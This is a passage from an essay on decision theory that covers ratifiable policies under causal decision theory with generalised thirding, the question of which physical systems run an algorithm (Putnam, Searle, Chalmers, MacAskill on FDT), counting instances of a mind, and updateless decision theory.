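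Other functions are not polynomials. In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drag that makes her choose at random 20% of the time. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate on both wakings with that same probability, so Theodora's probability on each waking is √(0.8p + 0.1), and no finite number of simulations can produce a square root exactly. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), so her best policy is always to cooperate.

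Simulations can come close to reproducing the square-root dependence. Theodora might run N simulations each time she wakes, find the fraction that cooperate, and apply the square-root formula to that fraction. As N grows, her behaviour approaches what Dorothea expects of her. Cooper and colleagues prove that such approximations exist for every continuous dependence function. They also prove that the best policies of the approximate problems, which are all ratifiable in those problems, converge on the best policies of the original problem.

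Dorothea's credence that she is choosing for herself is 1/(2N + 1), and her causal gain from cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1). As the approximation improves, she becomes almost certain that she is one of Theodora's simulations and that her choice hardly matters. The limit can also depend on the series of approximations. Each tiny ripple added to the dependence function can create new ratifiable policies, and with enough ripples, a contrived series can have ratifiable policies that converge on any policy. Only the best policies have ratifiable policies converging on them in every series.

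A more economical method uses the fact that CDT considers only one choice at a time. The model then has to be accurate only about small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. She can imagine that Theodora runs a single simulation on each waking, and cooperates with probability 0.949 if it cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. There are then three instances of Dorothea. Cooperating gains her 1.2 if she is simulated and costs her 1.6 if she is choosing for herself, and the drug reduces that cost from 2:

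2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = 0.27

So she is content to cooperate. The model is wrong about larger changes. It implies that Theodora would cooperate with probability 0.527 if Dorothea always defected, but the true probability is 0.316. However, a follower of CDT never has to consider a change that large. Such local models exist exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every policy.

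The drawback is that Dorothea's model of Theodora has to change with what Dorothea expects to do herself. If she expected to cooperate half the time, she would have to imagine that Theodora responds to simulations differently. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and treat the agent's policy as evidence about the simulations but not as a cause of them. Dorothea therefore learns what is going on in Theodora's head partly by noticing what she herself is inclined to do.

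### Weights in place of simulations

Since only slopes matter, Cooper and colleagues go on to drop the simulations altogether. They call their rule Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), because "Generalised Thirding" is their name for thirding in problems other than Sleeping Beauty. For each dependant j, the agent needs a weight ρⱼ, which cannot be negative, and a response τⱼ(a) to each act a. They must satisfy

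Fⱼ(π + ε(a − π)) = Fⱼ(π) + ε × ρⱼ × (τⱼ(a) − Fⱼ(π)) + a remainder that is negligible beside ε

Here π is the policy the agent expects to follow, and ε is a small step from it towards always doing a. When her policy moves towards a, the dependant's policy moves towards τⱼ(a), ρⱼ times as fast. She then reasons as a thirder would, with two changes. She multiplies dependant j's expected number of choices by ρⱼ before dividing up her credence. And if she supposes that she is at one of those choices and does a, she expects the dependant to act as τⱼ(a) specifies. For an exact copy, the equation holds if ρⱼ is 1 and τⱼ(a) is to do a, and the rule is then ordinary thirding.

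Many weights satisfy the equation. Take the 75% predictor, and suppose the chooser expects to take one box. With a weight of 1, her credence that she is the prediction is 1/2, and if she is, taking both boxes would lower the chance of the million from 75% to 25%. With a weight of 2, her credence is 2/3, but taking both boxes would lower the chance only to 50%. When the visible prize is $400,000, her expected gain from one-boxing is $100,000/(1 + ρ), so the weight ρ affects the size of the gain but not its sign.

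The main theorem extends the result for exact copies to all differentiable dependence functions. Under CDT with GGT, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the slope of the ex ante payoff is zero or negative in the direction of every act, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. The proof is similar, but the slope towards an act now equals the agent's causal gain from choosing that act over following her policy, multiplied by the weighted number of choices she expects.

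When a simulation model exists, the agent can use the number of simulations as the weight, and GGT then gives her the same beliefs as the model. But a weight is not always a possible number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues describe a dependence function, 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴), that allows a weight of 2 at p = 1/2. Two simulations could produce a response this steep only if each settled the outcome by itself. That is impossible, so any simulation model of this function needs more than two simulations on average.

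GGT also handles the twins in differently coloured shoes, since it lets each give some credence to being in the other's position.

### The poisoned wine

The theorem does not apply to a dependant whose behaviour changes discontinuously. Suppose an agent has a bottle of wine that a predictor poisoned yesterday if and only if he foresaw any chance that she would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The probability of poison jumps from 0 if she is certain not to drink to 1 if there is any chance that she will. Her best policy is never to drink.

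But if she expects to follow that policy, the wine in front of her must be good. If she is the real agent, she would gain 1 by drinking it. If she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the bottle alone whether or not it contains poison. Any nonzero credence that she is real therefore gives her a reason to drink, so the best policy is not ratifiable.

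She could avoid this conclusion by being certain that she is not the real agent. Cooper and colleagues rule that out by requiring a theory of self-locating beliefs to be "faithful". If there is some chance that an exact copy of the agent exists, a faithful theory gives her some credence that she is that copy. It also implies that, if she is the copy, her doing an act makes the copy more likely to do it than any other choice would.

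Or she could suspect poison while still being sure she will never drink. Odds of 1 to 100 that the wine is poisoned would be enough to stop her from drinking. But there is no chance of a poisoned bottle under the policy she expects to follow, and a theory is "fanciful" if it ever gives credence to such a situation. Cooper and colleagues prove that in the wine case, no theory that is faithful and not fanciful makes the best policy ratifiable. GGT is faithful and not fanciful wherever it applies, so no extension of it that keeps both properties could cover the wine case.

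Allowing fanciful beliefs brings a different problem. Cooper and colleagues construct a series of cases in which the dependants copy the agent's policy but round her probability down to the nearest step, and the steps become arbitrarily small. All policies on the same step have the same results, and each is the best available for some range of payoffs. Her beliefs are not allowed to depend on the payoffs, so a theory that always supported the best policy would have to support it throughout that range on the same beliefs. It could do so only if she believed that her act made no difference whenever she randomised. Every randomised policy, however bad, would then be ratifiable.

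How much this matters depends on whether a real predictor's response can ever jump when the agent's policy changes only slightly. A predictor who relies on a finite number of simulations cannot detect every tiny probability. Suppose he runs 100 simulations and poisons the wine if the agent drinks in at least one. The agent's best policy is then to drink with a probability of about 1 in 20,000, and this policy is ratifiable by the theorem for exact copies. The impossible case requires a predictor who can distinguish a very small probability from zero, perhaps by reading it in the agent's program code.

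### When the copies share their luck

Cooper and colleagues also assume that, once everyone's policies are fixed, the randomness in each choice is independent. To show why, they describe an agent who can buy one of two closed boxes for $1, or neither. A predictor has already simulated her and put $3 in the box the simulation did not buy, or in a random box if it bought neither.

If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, her best policy is to buy a box at random. She finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average, and this is also her only ratifiable policy. But if the agent is a program and the predictor has copied it along with the starting value of its random number generator, the agent and the simulation always buy the same box. That box is always empty, so the best policy is to buy neither.

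A program that expects to buy neither box has a causal reason to change its mind. If it is real, the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so buying one is worth 50 cents on average. If it is simulated, nothing it does matters, because the real program will buy nothing. Relaxing the requirement that the policy be ratifiable doesn't help either. Whatever the program initially believes about the simulation's choice, if it is real, it does better to buy the box it thinks the simulation was less likely to buy than to buy neither.

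### Are these beliefs reverse-engineered?

Cooper and colleagues start with the policy they want CDT to support and look for beliefs that would support it, whereas people normally decide what to believe about their situation before working out what to do. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats how to form self-locating beliefs and what quantity to maximise as separate questions. A causalist who also separates these questions will suspect that GGT is really ex ante planning.

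Cooper and colleagues do, however, limit how far an agent's beliefs can be tailored to the problem, by not letting them depend on her payoffs. Without that restriction the exercise would be trivial, since she could believe whatever made the best policy look best. With it, the same weights must work for every possible prize. Against the 75% predictor, the weights that lead the chooser to take one box when $400,000 is visible also lead her to take both when $600,000 is visible, and in each case that is the better policy.

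Good results are still weak evidence that a belief is true, as Conitzer had warned in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* In one example, Beauty wakes three times, cannot tell the wakings apart, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she is sure that her other two presses match each other, she gains $100 by pressing Right now, whether those presses are both Left or both Right. So she always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200.

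Conitzer then makes this game only 99% likely. The other 1% of the time, Beauty receives $100 for each press of Left. If she knows the true odds, she always presses Right and averages $99. If she has the odds backwards, she always presses Left and averages $201. The example depends on her certainty that her other choices match each other. If she can randomise, her best policy in the original game is to press Right about 15% of the time, for an average of $221, and accurate beliefs make that policy ratifiable. Even so, the mistaken Beauty's extra winnings don't show that her beliefs are accurate.

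A predictor with access to a program's code might read its probabilities directly, without sampling any acts. The most natural belief for the program would then be that it might be a policy the predictor is reading, but it may also have to give up this belief to get the right results. Cooper and colleagues test the idea on a variant of the $3 boxes. The predictor behaves as if he ran four simulations and left both boxes empty unless all four did the same thing. The best policy is to buy a box only about 5% of the time and, when buying, to favour one box over the other by nearly four to one.

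A program that thinks the predictor may be reading its policy has no reason to keep to this one. It would rather always buy box 2. If it is the real buyer, the $3 is more often in box 2. If it is the policy being read, choosing box 2 makes the predictor put the $3 in box 1, which the real buyer buys more often. Imagining four simulations solves the problem, even if the predictor never runs any. Cooper and colleagues also find the advice that comes from the more natural belief unintuitive, but a large part of their case against it is that it fails to support the best policy.

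They do suggest a reason for GGT that doesn't depend on its results. Perhaps an agent should judge whether she might be a given thing solely by how it behaves. She should then treat a forecast that is sure to match her choice as a copy of herself. Neal's argument relies on a conscious simulation, but by this standard a conclusion in the predictor's notes would serve equally well. This reason applies most clearly, though, to things that do exactly what the agent does. Theodora sometimes cooperates when Dorothea never would, and Dorothea invented the simulations that explain the difference.

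It is also hard to say what would make one of these credences correct. In the second version of the twins' problem, if Dorothea expects to cooperate, she can have a credence of 1/3 that she is choosing for herself. Another permissible choice of weights makes it 1/6, and by imagining more simulations she can make it as small as she likes. Learning more about Theodora would not help her decide which figure is right. Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*, argued that rational choices are sometimes independent of beliefs like these, and doubted that one could use choices to discover what the beliefs should be. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory finds the right decision without first calculating the probability of being in each position. Dorothea could likewise find the best value of p by maximising V(p), once she knows how Theodora's behaviour varies with hers. The credences show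 only that, if she follows that policy, causal reasoning will give her no reason to abandon it.

A committed causalist has a more serious reason to hesitate. Cooper and colleagues leave open how a dependence arises, so nothing in their definitions prevents a gene from being a dependant. In the earlier smoking example, smoking was worth 1 and raised the agent's credence in cancer, worth −10, from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose she regards her policy as evidence about the gene in the same way, and gives the gene a weight of 1. Her credence that she is choosing in the gene's place is then 1/2, and her expected gain from abstaining is

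½ × 0.6 × 10 − ½ × 1 = 2.5

She abstains, as a follower of EDT would. By the same reasoning, she takes one box against a predictor who only sorts people into categories. Much of the reason for holding CDT was to avoid this kind of advice. To avoid it here, a causalist would have to exclude genes and statistical categories from the list of dependants while keeping simulations and twins. The dependence functions can't distinguish the two groups, since a gene and a simulation can have the same function. She could include only systems that run the agent's own algorithm, but then she needs a way to tell which systems those are.

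## Is there a fact about which physical systems run an algorithm?

A causalist who says that simulations depend on the choice but genes do not needs a fact about which physical systems run the chooser's algorithm, and so does a follower of functional decision theory (FDT). Some philosophers deny that there is such a fact. They hold that a physical system runs an algorithm only under some description, and that even a rock can be described as running any algorithm if the description is elaborate enough.

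### A rock that takes one box

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the standard for implementation that Putnam needs. It requires a mapping from the system's physical states to the automaton's states such that, when one physical state causes another, the automaton's rules lead from the first one's counterpart to the second's.

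Putnam assumes that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from some natural clock always reaches it. The states a rock passes through from 12:00 to 12:07 can be grouped by minute into seven sets, s₁ to s₇. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between states A and B. If A corresponds to being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B to being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock goes through ABABABA. The same method works for deliberation about Newcomb's problem, simplified here to seven steps.

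| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Putnam's automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| A one-boxer | Read | Recall | Value one | Value both | Compare | Decide | One box |
| A two-boxer | Read | Recall | Value one | Value both | Compare | Decide | Both boxes |

Putnam argued against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right automaton, because a rock would then have every mind at once. This is a problem for decision theory because the rock would also run both the one-boxer's algorithm and the two-boxer's.

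Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of movement among its molecules has the formal structure of WordStar, a word processor, so by the textbook definition the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought this was a symptom of a deeper problem. He argued that we define computers in terms of zeros and ones, which trained pigeons could in principle stand for, whereas we define carburettors by their physical effects, so nobody claims to make them out of pigeons. He expected that a stricter definition requiring causal relations between program states could exclude the wall, but he thought a voltage or a pigeon would still count as a 1 only because somebody treated it as one. *Searle's Wall* (2013) replies that similar arguments about motion and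 meaning lead to conclusions that nobody accepts, and that Searle's treatment implies that nothing computes anything.

### Counterfactuals and parts

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock matches the automaton on only one occasion. An automaton's rules specify what would follow from every state, including states it doesn't enter on a given run. If the weather had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that Putnam's mapping doesn't cover. Nothing about the rock determines what it would do if the transparent box held $2 million either, whereas a real one-boxer would presumably take both boxes.

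The missing counterfactuals are easy to supply if the rock contains a clock, a part that goes through the same sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is set to. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's states to the states that the automaton actually goes through. With the dial at 2, we map them to a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and we use further dial positions in the same way until every state of the automaton has a counterpart. The rock then meets the stricter standard for any automaton without inputs.

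Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs helps, because the system then has to respond correctly to whatever it receives. But if the system records every input, a similar trick shows that it implements any automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second by this standard.

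Chalmers's solution uses a "combinatorial-state automaton", whose state is a list of components. Its rules determine each component's next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. To run the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the rules must still hold for combinations of values that never actually occur. A system could meet these conditions trivially only if every region recorded the state of every other region at every step. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step, which rocks and walls don't do, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

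Chalmers leaves some problems open. An imaginary system that did grow so fast would satisfy his definition, although he thinks it shouldn't count. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, since some computers move a stored value around in memory as space becomes free. One system can also satisfy the definition for many automata. Chalmers accepts this, because an observer who chooses between true descriptions doesn't make them true by choosing. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run several different complex automata at once. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several minds.

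It is also unclear why experience should depend on what a system would have done. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which one part of a conscious machine stays idle and someone cuts a connection that would have mattered only if that part had been active. By Chalmers's standard, the machine no longer runs the same automaton, but Maudlin doubts that the cut could take away its experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, returns to single runs and argues that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program.

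A trace would not be enough for control, even if it were enough for experience. If the one-boxer in the table had taken both boxes, the rock would have gone through the same states over the seven minutes, and only our labels for those states would have changed.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, applies this dispute to FDT using two calculators. One is ordinary. The other, from a foreign country, reverses the minus sign, so it shows −8 for 5 + 3 and 2 for 3 − 5. If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and no further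 fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm.

If he is right, FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem could depend on an arbitrary choice of notation. Under one interpretation, the predictor's machine runs the chooser's algorithm, so at 99% accuracy the expected value of taking one box is $990,000 and that of taking both is $11,000, as before. Under another, the machine runs a different algorithm, and FDT recommends that she take both.

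Counting more systems as running the algorithm does not help. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as the chooser's algorithm. If she supposes that the algorithm returns something else, she must also suppose that the economy behaves differently. If returning "one box" goes with a recession that would cost her $2 million, one-boxing is worth −$1,010,000, so FDT recommends taking both boxes for a reason unrelated to the boxes.

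### Translating the outputs

One reader of MacAskill's critique replied that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic (their states match one for one), so it doesn't matter whether we call their algorithms the same. If a chooser says "one box" and her simulation says "une boîte", she should consider the two outputs together.

Suppose the predictor's machine lights a red lamp if the simulated chooser takes one box and a green lamp if she takes both. A device then puts the million in the opaque box if the lamp is red.

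| The chooser's algorithm returns | Lamp | If red means "one box" | If red means "both boxes" | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Red | Machine agrees with her | Machine contradicts her | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Green | Machine agrees with her | Machine contradicts her | Empty |

The two interpretations differ on whether the machine runs her algorithm or its opposite. On both, the lamp is red when she takes one box and green when she takes both, and the money depends only on the lamp. The wiring between the lamp and the box gives each color its meaning, a role that Searle assigned to an observer. The minus sign is therefore harmless, provided that the machine's output varies with hers.

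MacAskill expects the same indeterminacy to affect any account of when one system's output depends on another's, but the example of the rock suggests otherwise. We have to work out what the chooser does before we can label the rock's seventh minute "one box". If we then find that we made a mistake, we change the label but expect nothing different of the rock. The calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune differ from the rock because we could still infer one display from the other if one calculator reversed the sign.

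The part of the economy would be like the rock if economists found the match only by choosing convenient labels, because its behavior would not vary with the chooser's output. It would be like the calculators if economists had studied its workings and could still learn from her choice what it would do next. She would then have as much reason to count it as to count a distant twin. Chalmers's conditions suggest that such a match is very unlikely for a complicated algorithm.

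The simpler an algorithm is, the more physical systems run it by accident. This is a problem for Soares, who relies on the part of you that chooses being small. If choosing one box is just comparing 990 with 11 and picking the larger, a pair of scales does the same when it tips towards 990 grams of flour and away from 11 grams of yeast. If the comparison had come out the other way, countless other things that depend on the same arithmetic would also have come out differently.

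Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, conceded in comments on MacAskill's critique that this is a main obstacle to a satisfying account. He also suggested treating these dependences as subjective, like the probabilities in an ordinary decision problem. That would be enough for an agent who only wants advice that fits her own beliefs, though Demski grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less. It gives weaker support to the idea of acausal control, because whether a choice settles a distant event would depend on what the person asking already believes. Someone who already knows the product, for example, learns nothing about one calculator from the other.

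### Sameness by degrees

FDT still lacks the theory of "algorithmic similarity" that Soares and Levinstein say it needs, and MacAskill thinks that any such theory will draw a sharp line in an implausible place. He starts with a physical process, such as a brain lesion, that causes both one-boxing and the presence of the million. FDT recommends taking both boxes here, just as it recommends smoking in the medical cases. He then makes the process gradually more complicated until it is a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation to taking one box.

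Several readers replied that good advice often switches suddenly. If one hotel's price creeps up past another's, a traveller changes hotels over a penny. Whether the reply works here depends on whether the value of one-boxing changes gradually too. Let d be the amount by which the chance of the million would rise if the chooser's algorithm returned "one box" instead of "both boxes". For a follower of FDT, the gain from taking one box is

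d × 1,000,000 − 1,000

| Dependence d | Gain from taking one box |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.98 | $979,000 |

If d rises smoothly along MacAskill's sequence, the recommendation switches where the two acts are equally good, as in the hotel case. But if a process either runs the algorithm or doesn't, d could jump from 0 to 0.98 in one step. The gain would then rise by $980,000 because of a tiny physical change, and MacAskill would be right to object. FDT therefore needs degrees of dependence as well as a test of whether a process runs the algorithm.

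The number of problems on which two programs agree does not show whether they run the same algorithm. A model might agree with the chooser on 99% of all decision problems and differ from her on Newcomb's problem. Or it might agree with her on Newcomb's problem for the wrong reason. A sign that permanently reads "one box" gives the same answer as a committed one-boxer, but it would still read "one box" if she changed her mind. Similarly, Chalmers's zero-printing machine can match the output of the prime-testing machine without testing for primes. FDT is stated in terms of computing the same function, but a mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so the theory needs a criterion beyond matching answers.

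Demski applied the idea of partial dependence to a predictor who knows only that the chooser is Scottish. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that tale is part of why she two-boxes. If her reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too. Suppose 80% of Scots take both boxes and the predictor follows the majority. If the 10% switched to one box, 70% would still take both, so his forecast would stay the same and d would be 0. If only 55% had taken both boxes to begin with, the same switch would leave 45%, which would reverse his forecast and make d equal 1. Partial similarity to a crowd could therefore give a follower of FDT either no reason or a very strong reason to take one box, depending on how evenly the crowd is divided.

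### A predictor who reasons about you

MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running anything like the chooser's algorithm. The predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, or might know what the chooser did last time. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she will struggle to leave it behind. As MacAskill reads FDT, it recommends taking both boxes in all these cases. He thinks this undermines the theory's original motivation, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

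Many of FDT's defenders are happy to take both boxes there. Demski suggests that problems where the prediction is merely evidence differ from problems where it depends on the chooser's reasoning. Another reader proposed asking how easily the chooser could make the predictor wrong. A Scot who takes both boxes can fool a predictor who looked only at her nationality, but not one who accurately simulated her taking both. These answers are consistent, but accepting them means giving up the claim that FDT recommends one-boxing against every good enough predictor.

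A predictor can also use reasoning that goes beyond statistics without following the same steps as the chooser. In the calculator example, the two possible products of 678 and 987 were 669,186 and 669,168. Someone deciding between them can multiply just the last digits, 8 and 7, to get 56. The product must end in 6, so it is 669,186. She has not done the long multiplication, and nothing on her notepad corresponds to the calculators' parts, so by Chalmers's standard she has not run their algorithm. Her answer is still tied to theirs by arithmetic, not chance.

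A predictor could prove from a chooser's program that it returns "one box" without running it. The prediction would still depend on the program's output in the way FDT requires, so that dependence does not require running the algorithm. The simulation argument does need something closer to a copy, because it relies on the chooser being unsure whether she is the predictor's simulation, and nobody deliberating about the boxes could suspect that she is a short proof.

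The predictor who relies on Soares's published opinions is an intermediate case. She needn't follow his reasoning. But he presumably reached those opinions by the same reasoning he would use in front of the boxes, so if it had led him to a different conclusion, he would have published something else. Her forecast therefore depends, through ordinary causes, on an earlier run of his procedure. If he has since changed his mind, her forecast is no longer connected to his current reasoning.

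### One machine or two

Even if everyone agreed that a machine runs the chooser's algorithm, thirders and halfers would still need to know how many instances it contains. For example, Neal's computer, which performs every operation twice, might contain one instance or two.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same state. He calls the view that they have two streams of experience Duplication, and the view that they share one Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and in an infinite universe that already contained every possible brain state, nobody could cause any pain. On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called this objection to Unification "wishful thinking", and it does rely on what we would like to be true.

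Another of Bostrom's arguments is harder to dismiss. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation wrongly. We trust our reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get a correct reading than a wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, that majority would disappear. Thirding also depends on counting identical experiences separately. If Sleeping Beauty's two wakings after tails are exactly alike and count as one experience, heads and tails each contain one, and a thirder who counts experiences gives heads a credence of 1/2.

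To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. A plane runs along the middle of every wire and component, and no current happens to cross it. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane, then pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, even though it doesn't block any current that was actually flowing. Before that, if something had obstructed one half of a wire, the current would have gone around it through the other half. Afterwards, each half would carry on independently.

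This suggests an answer to Neal's question. If a computer performs each operation twice but merges the results before the next operation, its two halves never work independently for long enough to support separate experiences, so it contains one mind. If it carries out two complete runs and compares them only at the end, it contains two. In intermediate cases, parts of the experience could exist twice. Bostrom also argues that a computer whose unreliable components produce the right run partly by luck could contain a fractional number of minds, such as 0.85, and that one whose halves are imperfectly insulated could contain, for example, 1.78.

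A thirder's credences depend on how many instances of the chooser there are. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin, guesses after heads, and simulates the chooser after tails. If his machine contains n simulated choosers, there is one instance after heads and 1 + n after tails.

| Count n | Thirder: heads | Thirder: I am simulated | Halfer: heads | Halfer: I am simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
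| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

So a thirder who learned that the predictor had insulated the wires in his computer should become more confident that the coin landed tails, even though the same signals run through the machine with or without the insulation.

The count can also change decisions. Suppose the transparent box holds $600,000. Judged in advance, taking both boxes is better by $100,000. If n is 1, a thirder expects to lose $66,667 by taking one box, so she rightly takes both. If she counts the machine as two instances and assumes that each alone controls the prediction, she expects to gain ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 600,000 = $200,000 by taking one box. She then wrongly takes one box because she has counted the same influence twice. If she instead gave each instance half the influence,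 her expected gain would be ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 600,000 = −$50,000, and she would take both.

The influence cannot always be shared out. With the usual prizes, the predictor's computer might do everything three times and keep the majority result, without any independent randomness. If it takes a majority after every operation, there is one simulated chooser, and CDT gives the usual gain of $499,500 for one-boxing. If it takes a majority only after three complete runs, there are three simulated choosers. The other two would outvote any one of them who chose differently, so none of them can affect the prediction alone. The real chooser's credence that she is real is 1/4, so her gain from taking one box is −¼ × 1,000 = −$250, and CDT recommends taking both. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on when the computer compares its results, while FDT recommends one box in both cases.

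Counting instances that affect nothing can still change a chooser's decision. In the coin-tossing predictor case with n = 1 and $400,000 visible, a thirder rightly takes one box and a halfer wrongly takes both. Suppose that two rocks trace the chooser's deliberation whichever way the coin lands, and that traces count as instances. The thirder's credence in heads rises from 1/3 to 3/7, but she still takes one box because her expected gain from doing so falls but stays positive. The halfer's expected gain from one-boxing rises from −$50,000 to about +$8,300, so she switches to one box. Her choice therefore depends on whether Putnam and Bishop are right that such traces count as instances.

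### Who needs an answer

A follower of CDT who is certain that she is the real chooser does not need to know which physical systems run her algorithm. She takes both boxes however the predictor made its prediction, even if it ran her algorithm.

For the simulation argument to work, the chooser has to be able to suspect that she is the simulation, which is a question about minds and evidence, but she needs only a rough count of the simulated choosers. If n simulated choosers each control the prediction, her credence that she is simulated is n/(n + 1). At the usual stakes, one-boxing is better whenever n is above 1/1000. For the automaton that collects puppies, n has to be above 1/2, so a machine that contained 0.4 of a chooser would not be enough.

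A follower of EDT doesn't have to know which physical systems run her algorithm. If she is a halfer, though, she needs to count her instances within each world, unless she judges whole policies by her earlier beliefs. The generalised thirding of Cooper and colleagues also works without a true count, but a causalist who uses it and still wants to smoke has to justify leaving out genes.

Demski says he would need a fact about which computations are running even without FDT, both to handle uncertainty about where he is and because he thinks whether an organism suffers depends on what it computes. This is a fair reply to a causalist who relies on thirding over her possible copies. It doesn't work against Searle, who rejects that view of the mind, or against a two-boxer who never doubts that she is real.

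FDT depends most on an answer, although it needs to settle a narrower question than Putnam's. Its followers have to know what would be different if their algorithm returned something else, but they don't need a list of everything that runs it. Kocurek argues that this requires them to suppose something impossible only if a fairly strong assumption holds, which is rare for human beings but may be the case for artificial agents. Nearly everyone agrees about what would vary with what for two calculators with the same circuits, or for a program and its backup. But FDT does not yet give a way to work out d for a person and someone who has thought hard about her, and she should leave the thousand dollars behind only if d is above 0.001.

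## How an agent could find its own instances

An agent can look for what depends on its choice by writing the whole world as a computer program and finding the places where that program uses the agent's algorithm. Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced what became updateless decision theory, starts from this idea. The agent is a program, S, that can read its own code. It receives a string, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. If a world program runs S on X, what happens next in that program depends on S's output.

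Such an agent looks for every place where the world program runs S on X and works out how the program would continue after each possible output, without having to ask which instance it is. If S's output makes no difference to some world program, the agent can ignore that program without first deciding how likely it is to be there.

### Points of control

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a program of this kind. The agent starts with $100. After heads, the program runs S to determine whether the agent hands over the money. After tails, it runs a predictor and adds $10,000 if the predictor outputs that S would have paid after heads. The use of S after heads is easy to find, but whether S also runs after tails depends on the predictor's code, which Dai doesn't show and which need not contain S.

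Let d be the amount by which the chance of a favourable prediction rises if S returns "pay" rather than "refuse". The expected gain from paying is then

½ × 10,000 × d − ½ × 100

so the agent should pay if d is above 0.01. This d is the same quantity that functional decision theorists need in Newcomb's problem, and Dai doesn't explain how to calculate it. He assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that forms beliefs about the likely consequences of each output, and he calls reasoning under mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

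In later forum discussion, one participant concluded that finding the points from which an agent controls the world was essentially part of the mathematical intuition subroutine. Another reader called it cheating to choose the right strategies and then assume that the subroutine would produce them. A defender replied that he was only giving an existence proof, showing that an agent with the right mathematical intuition would behave correctly. He considered how to build that intuition a separate question. His reply is a fair defence of the theory's consistency, but it doesn't help an agent that doesn't yet know where its instances are.

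The example programs also make the problem look easier than it is, because whoever writes them has already decided that the predictor and the real chooser both run S. One commenter compared this decision to drawing an arrow from a shared computation in Yudkowsky's diagrams, and warned that without a precise criterion it could be wrong or beg the question.

### Searching for proofs

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev replaced the unspecified intuition with a definite procedure in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). His agent can read its own code and the code of the world program, and nothing in either is random. Newcomb's problem becomes

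world = 1,000,000 × [agent = 1] + 1,000 × [agent = 2]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The agent returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. The first term stands for the prediction and the second for the real choice.

The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent = a, then world = u". It then returns the act that goes with the highest payoff it has found. Here two short proofs are available from the world program alone:

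If agent = 1, then world = 1,000,000

If agent = 2, then world = 1,000

So the agent takes one box. It never considers winning $1,001,000, because no single value of "agent" produces that sum. A two-boxer will object that the program treats two events as one, and that the real choice affects only the second term.

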